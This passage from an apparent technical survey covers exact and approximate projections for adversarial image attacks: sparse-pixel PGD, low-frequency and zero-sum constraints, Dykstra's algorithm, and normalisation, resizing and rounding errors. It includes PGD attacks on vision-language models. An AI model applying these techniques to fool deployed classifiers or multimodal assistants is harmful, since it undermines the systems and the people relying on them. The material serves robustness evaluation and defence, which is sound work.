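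Results for adversarially trained networks were more mixed. L1 Auto-PGD kept 97% of its success at a cap of 32/255 on a network trained against L1 attacks. On two networks trained against L-infinity attacks, it missed the 95% target at every cap tested, even 64/255. This may be because such training mainly protects against many small changes, so attacks with large changes work better. SLIDE, however, met the target on the same two networks, at 64/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Shirian and colleagues conclude that no cap suits every attack and model, and that an L1 limit alone does not describe how an attack distributes its changes.

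### Changing at most k pixels

Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, had already found an exact projection for a limit on the number of changed pixels, combined with the L-infinity budget and the valid range. It has three steps:

1. Clip every colour value to its feasible interval.
2. For each pixel, calculate how much its clipped change reduces the squared distance to the proposed image, compared with leaving the pixel unchanged.
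3. Keep the changes to the k pixels with the largest reductions, and return all the others to their clean values.

For example, let ε = 0.2 and k = 1, so that only one of two grey pixels may change. Pixel A has a clean value of 0.95 and a proposed value of 1.55. Clipping gives 1.00, so the squared distance to the proposed value falls from 0.6² = 0.36 to 0.55² = 0.3025, a reduction of 0.0575. Pixel B has a clean value of 0.5 and a proposed value of 0.8. Clipping gives 0.7, so the squared distance falls from 0.3² = 0.09 to 0.1² = 0.01, a reduction of 0.08. The projection keeps the change to B because it reduces the distance more, even though the proposed change to A is twice as large.

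Ranking pixels by the size of their clipped change can also fail. A pixel with a clean value of 0.9 and a proposed value of 1.9 can change by only 0.1, half as much as B, but changing it saves 1² − 0.9² = 0.19. In a colour image, a pixel's saving is the sum of the savings from its three colour values.

The set of permitted images isn't convex. An image that changes only A and an image that changes only B both satisfy the limit, but the image halfway between them changes both pixels. The projection is still exact because the pixels' contributions to the distance add up. For any choice of k pixels, the squared distance to the proposed image is

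(squared distance if nothing changes) − (sum of the savings of the chosen pixels).

Each pixel's saving is independent of which other pixels are chosen, so choosing the k pixels with the largest savings gives the smallest distance. Because the set of allowed images is not convex, two pixels can tie, and then there is more than one nearest image.

Croce and Hein built an attack called PGD₀ on this projection, with steps that follow the raw gradient, scaled to a fixed total size. Sign steps would suit this projection badly because, starting from the clean image, they would move every value equally far, so all pixels with enough room would tie. In their PGD₀ experiments, Croce and Hein limited the number of changed pixels and enforced the valid range but set no smaller L-infinity budget, so a chosen pixel could take any colour.

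They compared PGD₀ with CornerSearch, their own black-box attack, which tries extreme colours on one pixel at a time and then tests random combinations of the most effective changes. On MNIST, PGD₀ was the strongest attack they tested when it could change four or more pixels. On CIFAR-10, it came close to CornerSearch and took 0.19 seconds per image, compared with 3.6 for CornerSearch. On larger photographs, with a limit of 100 pixels, PGD₀ succeeded on 39.3% of images and CornerSearch on 64.0%.

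PGD₀ was also fast enough for adversarial training. With ten changed pixels allowed, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network kept 7.0% accuracy under PGD₀ and 2.2% under CornerSearch. Training on images perturbed by PGD₀ raised these figures to 54.8% and 46.0%.

The same projection works when every pixel has its own cap. To make changes hard to see, Croce and Hein based each cap on how much the image varies around that pixel, both horizontally and vertically. A pixel in an area of uniform colour, or on a perfectly horizontal or vertical edge, cannot change. Even with these caps, PGD reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 27.6% by changing up to 100 pixels.

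### Why an exact projection was not enough

Zhong and Liu (2024) found in *Sparse-PGD* that PGD₀ is very likely to get stuck at a local maximum. One reason may be that the projection returns every pixel outside the top k to its clean value after each step. Suppose the attack may change only one pixel and has already changed it by 0.5. Another pixel can replace it only by changing more than 0.5 in a single step, because the next projection erases any smaller change. Each projection finds the nearest permitted image, but the search rarely tries a new set of pixels.

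Sparse-PGD stores the size of the changes separately from their location, using a proposed change for every colour value and a score for every pixel. The perturbation includes only the proposed changes at the k pixels with the highest scores. The attack updates the proposed changes with ordinary sign steps, clipping to the valid range, and updates the scores using their own gradient, so a pixel outside the top k can rise in the ranking over several steps. Like RGD's hidden perturbation, the scores preserve information that projection would erase. Small changes in the scores often leave the top k the same, so the program draws new random scores if the attack has not succeeded and the chosen pixels stay the same for three steps in a row.

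One version of the attack uses the gradient to update the proposed changes only at the chosen pixels, while the other updates them at every pixel, weighted by the pixels' scores. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when an attack may change 20 of the 1,024 pixels, using the stronger version of Sparse-PGD for each network. The last column counts an image as robust only if it resists Sparse-RS, a random search that uses no gradients, and both versions of Sparse-PGD.

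| Training | PGD₀ | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Against L-infinity attacks (PORT) | 21.4% | 9.1% | 8.5% | 6.7% |
| Against L1 Auto-PGD | 39.8% | 17.9% | 25.0% | 16.9% |
| Against PGD₀ | 56.0% | 9.9% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| Against PGD₀, with TRADES | 61.1% | 27.3% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Against Sparse-PGD | 78.0% | 75.3% | 36.2% | 36.2% |
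| Against Sparse-PGD, with TRADES | 86.1% | 81.7% | 61.8% | 61.7% |

TRADES is a training loss that also penalises differences between a network's outputs on clean and attacked images. The networks trained on PGD₀ images seemed fairly robust against PGD₀, but the combined attack reduced their accuracy to below 5%. A network trained against L1 attacks did much better, even though its training never limited the number of changed pixels.

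Gradient attacks under a pixel limit remain a problem even with Sparse-PGD. On the networks trained against it, the random search lowered accuracy by a further 20 to 39 points, a clear sign of gradient masking. Zhong and Liu attribute the masking to the non-convex set, because projecting onto it often turns an update well away from the gradient's direction. The 61.7% in the last row also depends heavily on how long the random search ran, since the search was still improving after 10,000 iterations.

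Adding an L-infinity budget to Sparse-PGD only requires clipping the proposed changes to the feasible interval instead of the whole valid range. The scores work as before. Zhong and Liu tested this on an ordinary network that correctly classified 83.0% of clean images from a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They confined the changes to a fixed shape whose position the attack could choose. A circle of 208 pixels reduced accuracy to 44.2% with a budget of 8/255 and to 8.8% with a budget of 64/255. A letter "A" of 1,747 pixels reduced accuracy to 2.0% at 8/255, so a larger budget could make little further difference.

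### A fixed mask of editable pixels

Limiting which pixels may change is much simpler if they are chosen in advance, as when an attacker can edit only the border of a photograph. The interval for each locked value then contains only its clean level, while the editable values keep their usual intervals. The permitted set is still a box, so clipping remains an exact projection. The locked values can be reset before or after the other clips, because the clean level is always within the budget and the valid range. The same restriction works with the L1 and L2 projections, where each locked value stays at its clean level.

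Locking a value at some other level is safe only if that level is within the feasible interval. Locking the change to a black pixel at −ε stays within the budget but makes the pixel's value negative, which is outside the valid range, so no image satisfies all the constraints.

In *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, Olivier and Raj (2023) use locked values to estimate how common adversarial examples are. They choose a random perturbation in which every value changes by +ε or −ε, and put the values in a random order. PGD may alter only the first m values, and they use binary search to look for the smallest m that lets it fool the model. If adversarial examples are rare, m has to be large. Under an L-infinity budget, the attack needs only one extra line of code, which resets the locked values after each projection. The L2 version limits the angle between the perturbation and a random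 direction. That limit involves all the values at once, so Olivier and Raj had to derive a separate projection for it.

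## Adding a linear constraint: low-frequency and zero-sum perturbations

A linear constraint fixes a weighted sum of the changes to an image. For example, an attacker may require the changes to add up to zero, which keeps the average brightness the same. Limiting a perturbation to broad, smooth patterns takes thousands of such constraints. Projecting onto either kind of constraint and clipping are both simple, but doing one after the other usually breaks the constraint that was applied first.

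### The cosine transform

The discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG compression also uses, rewrites a grid of numbers as a sum of wave patterns. These range from a uniform tone through broad waves (low frequencies) to fine stripes and checks (high frequencies). For one colour channel X of d by d pixels, Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, give the coefficient of the wave with frequencies j and k as

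V(j, k) = N(j)·N(k) · Σ X(a, b) · cos[π(a + ½)j/d] · cos[π(b + ½)k/d].

The sum runs over all rows a and columns b, starting from 0. N(0) is √(1/d), and N is √(2/d) for every other frequency.

A row of three pixels has only three waves, proportional to (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, −1) and (1, −2, 1). Suppose an attack proposes to change the pixels by (18, 6, 0) brightness levels. This equals

8·(1, 1, 1) + 9·(1, 0, −1) + 1·(1, −2, 1).

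Deleting the wave (1, −2, 1) removes the highest frequency and leaves (17, 8, −1), which falls in equal steps. Deleting the uniform tone instead subtracts the average change, 8, from each pixel's change and leaves (10, −2, −8), which adds up to zero.

With the factors N, the transform preserves Euclidean distance, so the squared distance between two perturbations is a sum with one term per wave. Keeping the permitted coefficients and setting the others to zero therefore gives the nearest permitted perturbation, which makes it an exact projection. Clipping is also exact, because the squared distance can be written as a sum with one term per pixel. When both constraints apply, the problem can no longer be solved separately for each wave or each pixel.

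Below, P is the projection that deletes the forbidden waves. The perturbations that P leaves unchanged form a subspace, which means adding two of them or multiplying one by a number gives another permitted perturbation.

### What low-frequency attacks achieve

Guo and colleagues wanted black-box attacks to need fewer queries. Keeping only the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction reduces a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels from 150,528 adjustable numbers to 2,352. A white-box Carlini-Wagner attack limited to these coefficients still succeeded on every image, with a mean squared change 2.5 times as large as without the limit. With only 147 coefficients, it succeeded on 56% of images.

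The smaller search space reduced the median number of queries for black-box attacks, from 4,020 to 1,128 for the Boundary Attack and from 22,389 to 12,444 for a targeted attack that estimates gradients from random noise. *GSBA$^K$* (2025) still samples its noise from a low-frequency subspace of this kind, using 6.25% of the coefficients.

*On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (Sharma, Ding and Brubaker, 2019) tested whether the benefit comes from low frequencies or just from searching fewer dimensions. It compared masks on ImageNet that kept equal numbers of low, middle, high or random frequencies. Low frequencies worked best in every setting, so the number of dimensions cannot be the whole explanation.

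The low-frequency attack did worse than an unrestricted attack on an undefended network. On an adversarially trained network, it did better with one untargeted step but not with ten. Its largest gains came when the attacker made images on that network and a defence then cleaned them before classification. A denoiser that had won a 2017 competition gave no extra protection against low-frequency changes, but these changes were visible at the budget of 16/255.

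If a restriction makes a white-box attack stronger, the unrestricted search must have missed some successful perturbations, as with the capped L1 attacks. But on the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, restricting perturbations to low frequencies lowered the success rate from 54.6% with all 32 by 32 frequencies to 46.4% with the lowest 16 by 16 and 26.5% with the lowest 4 by 4.

The frequencies that matter most also depend on the images and the training. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich et al., 2021) found that high-frequency attacks worked better on ordinary CIFAR-10 networks and low-frequency attacks worked better on adversarially trained ones. On ImageNet, the gradients were concentrated in low and middle frequencies with either kind of training.

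Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, found little difference between frequency bands when they attacked Qwen3-VL-2B, a vision-language model that answers questions about images. On 400 images with a budget of 8/255, the success rate was 81.25% without a frequency limit, 79.00% with low frequencies and 82.25% with high frequencies. Each figure has a standard error of about two percentage points, so chance could explain the differences.

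Low frequencies are useful in practice because they survive compression. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) reports that JPEG at quality 50 keeps at least 95% of the low-frequency energy but only 56.5% of the high-frequency energy. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) argues that limiting attacks to low frequencies is inherently inefficient, because the gradient of the low-frequency constraint opposes the gradient of the attack. That argument concerns an objective that pulls the image back towards its natural state. By contrast, orthogonally projecting the attack's gradient g onto a subspace can shorten it but cannot reverse it, because the inner product of g and its projection Pg is the squared length of Pg, which is never negative.

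### Where the projection goes

These attacks apply the frequency projection at different points.

| Attack | Order of operations | Constraint enforced last |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, gradient estimation | low-frequency gradient estimate, step, clip | budget |
| Sharma and colleagues | project the gradient, sign step within the budget, project the perturbation | frequency |
| Maiya and colleagues | project the gradient, sign step, budget | budget |
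| Wani and colleagues | sign step, project the perturbation, clip | budget |

Sharma and colleagues place the projection inside the loss, so the network receives x + Pδ. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to δ is Pg, where g is the gradient at the network's input. They limit δ to the budget, but Pδ can exceed it. In the three-pixel row with a budget of 8, δ = (8, 8, 2) is within the limit, but removing its highest frequency gives (9, 6, 3), which is not.

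In the other three attacks, the frequency limit is only approximate. Clipping the smooth change (17, 8, −1) to the budget gives (8, 8, −1), which contains the highest frequency again. Taking the sign of the smooth gradient (5, 2, −1) gives (1, 1, −1), which also contains the highest frequency. Maiya and colleagues point out that excluded frequencies return in this way, and accept it to stay compatible with AutoAttack. Their L2 steps don't take the sign, so they stay within the chosen frequencies.

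In *Frame the adversary*, Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues (2026) make the broader criticism that in the usual frequency attack, the transform affects the gradient, but the projection still uses an ordinary budget that ignores the transform. They replace this budget with a weighted limit on the perturbation's frequency content and derive the projection for that set. The step and the constraint then match, but the attack no longer tests robustness under an L-infinity budget.

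### Project before taking the sign

A sign step followed by P can move the image in the wrong direction. Suppose an image has two colour values, the perturbation must be a multiple of (1, −2), and the gradient is g = (10, 1). The projection of a vector v onto this line is

Pv = [(v₁ − 2v₂)/5] · (1, −2).

The sign step is (1, 1), and its projection is (−0.2, 0.4). The projected step changes the linear approximation of the loss by 10 × (−0.2) + 1 × 0.4 = −1.6, so it lowers the loss instead of raising it.

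Projecting the gradient first gives Pg = (1.6, −3.2), whose sign vector is (1, −1). This vector is not a multiple of (1, −2), so the attack projects again and gets (0.6, −1.2). The linear loss now rises by 10 × 0.6 − 1 × 1.2 = 4.8.

This order never lowers the linear loss. For a Euclidean projection onto a subspace, the product of g with Pv equals the product of Pg with v. With v = sign(Pg), the gain is therefore

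g · P sign(Pg) = Pg · sign(Pg) = |(Pg)₁| + |(Pg)₂| + …,

which is the L1 norm of Pg. In the example this is 1.6 + 3.2 = 4.8. The gain is zero only if Pg is zero, in which case no permitted direction raises the linear loss. If the sign comes first, the gain is Pg · sign(g), which is negative when the entries of Pg with the wrong sign outweigh the rest.

Sharma and colleagues use the safe order, because the gradient of their loss is already projected and they also project the final perturbation. Wani and colleagues take the sign first. Their high success rates suggest that this rarely made the attack fail, but it may have weakened the attack more in some frequency bands than in others. Repeating the comparison with Pg would remove that uncertainty.

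The guarantee covers the step before the program enforces the budget. With only a box constraint, clipping a sign step never moves a value against its gradient, but projecting jointly onto the box and a linear constraint can. A safer option is to step along Pg itself, without taking the sign. If an exact joint projection follows, the linear loss cannot fall, but the attack needs a step size suited to raw gradients.

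### Clipping breaks the sum

Suppose the zero-sum constraint applies to three pixels with a budget of 8 levels, and the pixels are far enough from black and white that the valid range doesn't matter. If the proposed change is (18, 6, 0), subtracting the average gives (10, −2, −8), and clipping to the budget gives (8, −2, −8), which adds up to −2. Subtracting the new average of −2/3 restores the zero sum but raises the first change to 8.67, which exceeds the budget.

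The joint projection is (8, −1, −7). It subtracts the same number from every proposed change and then clips, choosing the number so that the result sums to zero. Here the number is 7, which gives (11, −1, −7) before clipping. All pixels share one number for the same reason that they share one threshold in the L1 projection.

The same method works for any single equation w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … = b. The program searches for a λ such that the equation holds after it subtracts λwᵢ from each proposed change and clips the result to the feasible interval. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2020) uses an exact projection of this kind in FAB, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack. Its equation is a linear approximation of the boundary between two labels. The projection takes O(d log d) time, like the joint L1 projection. DeepFool, an earlier attack,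 projects onto the boundary and then clips, so it can miss the nearest valid image.

A frequency limit involves many more equations. Sharma and colleagues use images of 299 by 299 pixels, and keeping only the lowest 128 by 128 frequencies sets 73,017 coefficients to zero in each colour channel. The joint projection then has that many unknowns instead of one, so it requires an iterative method.

### Alternating projections and Dykstra's algorithm

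Alternating projections are the simplest iterative method. The program clips, applies P, and repeats until both constraints hold closely enough. If the sets are convex and share a point, the method converges to a shared point. The sets here always share one, because a perturbation of zero satisfies both constraints.

Alternating projections may not reach the nearest point that satisfies both constraints. If the clip comes first, (18, 6, 0) becomes (8, 6, 0), and subtracting the average gives (3.33, 1.33, −4.67). This satisfies both constraints, so the method stops there, 16.1 levels from the proposed change, although the joint projection is only 14.1 levels away. Subtracting first happens to reach the joint projection here, but *Matrix Nearness Problems Revisited* (2026) notes that alternating projections usually miss the nearest point when the sets are not flat.

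Dykstra's algorithm, published in 1983, corrects this. It remembers what each projection removed and adds it back before applying the same projection again. For the box and a subspace, only the clip needs such a correction, because P would delete anything it had removed before:

```
d = proposed perturbation
r = 0
repeat:
    y = clip(d + r)
    r = d + r − y
    d = P(y)
```

On the same example, it gives the following perturbations d.

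| Round | Alternating projections | Dykstra's algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3.33, 1.33, −4.67) | (3.33, 1.33, −4.67) |
| 2 | no change | (6.44, −0.22, −6.22) |
| 3 | no change | (7.48, −0.74, −6.74) |
| 4 | no change | (7.83, −0.91, −6.91) |
| Limit | (3.33, 1.33, −4.67) | (8, −1, −7) |

In the first round, the clip removes 10 levels from the first pixel. Dykstra's algorithm adds these back before the second clip, so the first pixel returns to its bound and the others adjust. Boyle and Dykstra later proved that the method converges to the nearest common point of any closed convex sets that overlap. *On the finitary content of Dykstra's cyclic projections algorithm* (2023) restates this theorem.

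The theorem does not guarantee fast convergence. *On Dykstra's algorithm* (Bauschke, Burachik and colleagues, 2020) shows that the algorithm can stall for an arbitrarily long time on a line and a square. A perturbation that has barely changed for several rounds may therefore still be far from the solution. *Exact Worst-case Performance of First-order Methods for Composite Convex Optimization* (2015) found numerically that Dykstra's worst case is about 18% larger than that of alternating projections, and recommends the simpler method when any common point is acceptable.

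An attack's final image only has to satisfy the constraints, so alternating projections are enough for that step. During the search, it is more useful to find the nearest point that satisfies them, because a poor projection can undo much of each gradient step.

### Dykstra's algorithm in a Wasserstein attack

*Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (Wu, Wang and Yu, 2020) tried Dykstra's algorithm on a more complicated set of linear constraints. The Wasserstein distance between two images is the least work needed to turn one into the other by moving brightness between pixels, where work is the amount moved times the distance. The attack searches over transport plans, which list how much brightness moves from each pixel to each other pixel. These amounts cannot be negative, those assigned to each original pixel must add up to its clean value, and the total work has a limit.

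Wu and colleagues first alternated between enforcing the limit on work and enforcing the other constraints, using Dykstra's corrections. This converged slowly in a test on a 10 by 10 image, and they replaced it with a search for a single number, λ, which sets the penalty per unit of work. For any λ, the program can solve for each original pixel separately. It then adjusts λ by bisection until the total work meets the limit, which usually took 15 rounds.

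The exact projection made the attack much stronger. An earlier attack from 2019 used an approximate projection that landed too far inside the limit. In one test, the correct point was 0.5 from the clean image, but the approximation returned points between 0.267 and 0.437 away. With small steps, this kept pulling the search back towards the clean image. At the largest budget tested on CIFAR-10, the network kept 65.6% accuracy under the approximate attack and 3.4% under the exact one.

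Wu and colleagues' fast projection does not enforce the valid pixel range. On MNIST, some pixels reached 4.12 on the 0-to-1 scale. Clipping these pixels would reduce the image's total brightness, and the Wasserstein distance is undefined between images with different totals. They therefore added a slower final projection that enforces all the constraints together. At the smallest MNIST budget, this raised the network's accuracy from 42.6% to 63.4%, so many of the apparently successful attacks had depended on invalid images.

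Projecting the image into the valid range only at the end also weakens the search, as it did for the capped L1 attacks. On one adversarially trained MNIST network, accuracy under the Frank-Wolfe attack rose from 4.8% to 39.6% as the budget increased fivefold. True robust accuracy can't rise with the budget, since a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. The attack had found changes that were effective only outside the valid range, and the final projection made them ineffective.

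### Shrinking towards the clean image

Multiplying the whole perturbation by one factor can also satisfy every constraint, and it takes less computation than the joint projection. For (10, −2, −8) and a budget of 8, the factor is 0.8 and the result is (8, −1.6, −6.4), which adds up to zero and stays within the budget. This result is slightly further from (10, −2, −8) than the joint projection is, at 2.59 levels instead of 2.45.

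In general, let rᵢ be the distance value i can move in the direction of δᵢ before reaching the end of its feasible interval. The scaling factor is the smallest rᵢ/|δᵢ| over all values that change, or 1 if that ratio exceeds 1. Scaling a perturbation adds no new frequencies, so a low-frequency perturbation stays low-frequency.

This works for any convex set that contains the clean image. The shrunken image lies on the line segment between the clean image and the original attacked image, so by convexity it is in the set whenever the attacked image is. If the attacked image breaks a constraint, the program shrinks the perturbation until the constraint holds, which eventually happens because the clean image satisfies it. FAB similarly shrinks successful perturbations, keeping 90% of the distance from the clean image each time.

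The method fails badly when a pixel value is already at the end of its range. If the second pixel in the example is black, it cannot get any darker, so its change of −1.6 forces the factor to 0 and the attack returns the clean image. A single such pixel causes this, and an MNIST digit has hundreds of black pixels. If the other two pixels are mid-grey, the joint projection instead gives (8, 0, −8).

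The attacker can also shrink towards a different permitted image. With the black pixel, the perturbation (−1, 2, −1) sums to zero, and each entry lies strictly inside its feasible interval. Averaging (8, −1.6, −6.4) and (−1, 2, −1) with weights 5/9 and 4/9 gives (4, 0, −4), which is permitted but only half as large as the joint projection. Shrinking therefore works best as a last correction after several rounds of Dykstra's algorithm, when the remaining violations are small. For pixels at the end of the range, it may be better to clip and accept a small error in the linear constraint.

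### Reporting the remaining violation

An evaluation with several constraints should state which of them the final images satisfy exactly and how far they violate the others. If the program clips last, every image is within the L-infinity budget and the valid range, so the measured accuracy is an upper bound on ordinary robust accuracy even if some high frequencies remain. It may not be an upper bound on accuracy under low-frequency attacks, because some of the successful attacks could depend on high frequencies that clipping reintroduced.

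If the program applies P last, the perturbation meets the frequency limit exactly, but the image may exceed the budget or the valid range. The result is then not an upper bound for either problem until the program corrects those violations and runs the model again on the corrected images.

The largest violation over all test images is more informative than the average, since a few images that violate the constraint could account for many of the successes. The natural measure of violation is the remaining sum in brightness levels for a zero-sum constraint, and the share of the perturbation's squared length in the forbidden frequencies for a frequency limit. Wu and colleagues published such a check on 100 MNIST images. After their final projection, the brightest pixel was 1.00003, and less than 0.0001% of the brightness was above the limit. The measurements should come from the saved image,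 because rounding to whole brightness levels can break a linear constraint again.

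## From computed perturbation to image file: normalisation, resizing and rounding

An attack program works on decimal numbers in memory, but an attacker usually has to submit an image file, which stores brightness as whole numbers. Software may then resize the image and rescale its colours before passing it to the network. Any of these conversions can make the perturbation exceed the budget, even if the clips enforced it correctly, or make the attack much weaker than expected from its settings.

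### PGD on two vision-language models

Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, ran untargeted PGD on LLaVA-1.5-13B (2023) and Llama 3.2 Vision (2024), two open-weight models that answer questions about images. They used 500 questions from VQA v2, a dataset of questions about photographs with human-written answers, and changed only the photographs. The attack took 5 steps of half a brightness level at the smallest budget and 30 steps of 16 levels at the largest.

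| Budget | LLaVA accuracy | Llama accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.4% | 42.8% |
| 2/255 | 80.4% | 36.2% |
| 8/255 | 79.0% | 33.0% |
| 16/255 | 76.8% | 36.2% |
| 128/255 | 67.4% | 37.4% |
| 255/255 | 51.4% | 31.4% |

At 4/255, Llama's accuracy was 32.4%. The scoring was lenient, since an answer counted as correct if it contained one of the human answers or appeared within one, so "no" would match "snow".

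Fox and colleagues conclude that Llama was the more robust model because its accuracy fell by fewer points, particularly at large budgets. At 8/255, however, Llama lost 9.8 points, or about 23% of its clean accuracy, while LLaVA lost 8.4 points, or about 10%. Llama's clean accuracy was also far below the 75.2% that its developer, Meta, had reported. Fox and colleagues think the likely causes were details of their set-up, such as the prompt format or the image preprocessing.

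The attack itself seems to have been weak. A budget of 255/255 permits every possible image, so PGD could have replaced the photograph with a grey square or a different scene, but LLaVA answered half the questions correctly. Llama was more accurate at 128/255 than at 4/255, although the larger budget allows every perturbation that the smaller one does. (Its accuracy on clean images was the same in both runs, so the runs probably used the same questions.) In Wani and colleagues' frequency experiments, an attack at 8/255 succeeded on 81% of images with another vision-language model.

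One possible cause is the loss. The formula in the paper includes the image and the question but no answer. If the program measured how well the model predicted the words of the question, raising that loss would not necessarily change the answer.

The range clip is another possible cause. After each step, the attack clips the image to the budget and to the valid range, which the paper gives as 0 to 1 "for normalised images". The paper does not define "normalised". If it means divided by 255, the range is correct, but the word often refers to a second rescaling, after which 0 and 1 no longer represent black and white.

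### Budgets on the normalised scale

Many networks expect colour values that have been centred and rescaled to match their training images. For the red values of ImageNet photographs, the usual average is 0.485 and the usual standard deviation is 0.229, so the program computes

v = (x − 0.485) / 0.229.

In the red channel, normalisation changes black to −2.12, white to 2.25 and a budget of 8/255 to 0.137. Green and blue use different constants, so a single budget on the normalised scale gives each colour a slightly different budget in brightness levels.

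If a program applies a budget of 8/255 directly to normalised values, red can change by only 0.0314 × 0.229 = 0.0072 on the 0-to-1 scale, or 1.8 levels. This makes the attack much weaker than intended, so the model looks more robust than it is. Even a budget of 255/255 would let red change by only 58 levels.

Clipping normalised values to between 0 and 1 does more damage. It confines red to between 0.485 and 0.714 on the original scale, or roughly levels 124 to 182. At a budget of 8 levels, a clean value below about 116 or above about 190 has no position that satisfies both clips, so the result depends on which clip comes last:

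- If the range clip is last, a black pixel rises to level 124, far outside the budget. Every image loses most of its contrast, even at a budget of zero.
- If the budget clip is last, a black pixel always ends at level 8 and a white one at 247, whatever the gradient. The image stays within the budget, but the attack can no longer search over those pixels.

The first of these errors would explain some of the results of Fox and colleagues, because it damages an image by a similar amount at every small budget. LLaVA lost 7.0 points at 2/255 and only 8.4 at 8/255, and Llama lost between 5.4 and 10.4 points at every budget. A poor search could produce the same pattern, so we can't identify the cause from these figures alone. Running the attack with a budget of zero would test for the error, since accuracy should then be the same as on clean images.

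The safest design treats normalisation as the first layer of the model and keeps the attack on the 0-to-1 scale:

```
function model(z):               # z holds values from 0 to 1
    return network((z − mean) / deviation)

lower = max(0, x − ε)
upper = min(1, x + ε)
z = x
repeat N times:
    g = gradient of L(model(z), y) with respect to z
    z = z + α · sign(g)
    z = min(upper, max(lower, z))
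```

The chain rule divides each gradient entry by the standard deviation, which is positive, so the signs do not change. An attack on normalised values can give the same result, but the program must convert the L-infinity budget, the pixel range and the step size for each colour channel. For example, a step of 2/255 becomes 0.034 for red.

Attack libraries handle normalisation differently. ARES, a robustness library, clips on the 0-to-1 scale but normalises the image before returning it, so users must reverse the normalisation before saving a file. Torchattacks takes values from 0 to 1 and has a setting for users whose images are already normalised. In *set_normalization_used*, the user talrub (2024) asked why this setting undoes the normalisation before the attack when the model was trained on normalised images. It does so because the library always clips to the range 0 to 1, and those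 limits correspond to black and white only on the original scale.

The unit of the budget also varies. The HEART library's guide, *Projected Gradient Descent*, tells users to specify pixels from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 255 to match their data. In MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.adv_robustness.attacks.iterative_gradient_method*, the budget is a proportion of the data range, so a budget of 0.3 means 76.5 levels for images from 0 to 255. In CleverHans, the budget has the same unit as the image, so 0.3 would mean 0.3 of a level for the same images.

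### A budget on the resized image

Most networks accept only one or a few image sizes, so software resizes a photograph before normalising it. If the attack starts after this step, its budget limits changes to the resized image but not directly to the original file.

Suppose the software halves the width of a row by averaging neighbouring pixels. Two pixels at levels 0 and 200 become one pixel at 100, and the attack raises it to 108. If the attacker enlarges the result by copying that pixel, both pixels in the file are at 108, so they differ from the originals by +108 and −92, although the resized pixel changed by only 8. The attacker could instead have raised both original pixels by 8, to 8 and 208, which also average 108.

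That correction is not always possible. Suppose resizing averages two pixels with values 100 and 255, giving 177.5. With a file budget of 8 levels, the first can rise to 108 but the second is already at the maximum, so the average can reach only 181.5. An attack on the resized image could raise it to 185.5. The evaluation could therefore count a success that no permitted file can produce, and the measured accuracy would no longer be an upper bound on robust accuracy for files.

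Bicubic resizing, a common method that produces sharper images, can cause the opposite problem because it gives some pixels negative weights. In one common version, a point halfway between two pixels has weights of −1/16, 9/16, 9/16 and −1/16 for the four nearest pixels in the row. Raising the middle two by 8 levels and lowering the outer two by 8 changes the result by 8 × 20/16 = 10 levels. A budget of 8 levels on the resized image excludes this change, even though no pixel in the file changes by more than 8.

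The solution is to include resizing in the model too and differentiate through it. The program then clips the full-size image, and the chain rule distributes the gradient over the original pixels. With plain averaging, the pixels in each averaged group receive gradients of the same sign, so a sign step moves them together. Pixels that the software crops away have a gradient of zero and keep their clean values. Some image software also rounds after resizing. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so the program has to ignore it when computing the gradient and include it in the final test.

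Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020), in *What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?*, argue that an attacker must change the image before any scaling, cropping or resizing, because those steps happen inside the classifier. White-box access lets the attacker study a private copy of the model, but the attack must still work on someone else's copy, which accepts only images. Claims about real attacks should meet this standard. A study that only compares networks can reasonably set its budget on the resized image if it says so.

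### Rounding as a projection

Rounding every colour value to the nearest whole level gives the nearest image that an 8-bit file can store, so it is a projection onto a grid. Like clipping, this projection is exact because each value can be chosen independently of the others.

If the budget is a whole number of levels, rounding cannot take a value out of the feasible box, because the clean value is also whole and so both ends of its interval are whole. With a clean value of 100 and a budget of 8, the allowed levels are 92 to 108. A value of 107.6 rounds to 108, and no value in the interval can round to 109. Clipping and then rounding therefore gives the nearest whole-level image in the feasible box.

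Rounding can push the change over the limit for many budgets written as decimals. A budget of 0.03 is 7.65 levels on the 0–255 scale, so a pixel value that starts at 100 can reach 107.65, which rounds to 108. The saved change is then 8 levels, which exceeds the budget.

| Budget | In levels | Largest whole change allowed | Change after rounding from the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 7.65 | 7 | 8 |
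| 0.031 | 7.905 | 7 | 8 |
| 8/255 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 25.5 | 25 | 25 or 26 |
| 0.3 | 76.5 | 76 | 76 or 77 |

Budgets of 0.1 and 0.3 equal 25.5 and 76.5 pixel levels, so the result depends on how the software rounds halves. Rounding the budget down to a whole number of levels before the attack starts avoids this problem. Papers often shorten 8/255 to 0.031, which strictly allows only seven levels.

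Truncation is riskier than rounding. It drops everything after the decimal point, as many programming languages do when converting a decimal number to a whole-number type. If a value at the lower limit of 92 is computed as 91.99999, rounding returns 92 but truncation returns 91, which is nine levels from the original pixel. Truncation also darkens the image by half a level on average if the fractions are evenly spread. Torchattacks' *Adversarial Attacks for PyTorch* describes an option that returns whole numbers from 0 to 255, and anyone using such an option should check whether it rounds or truncates.

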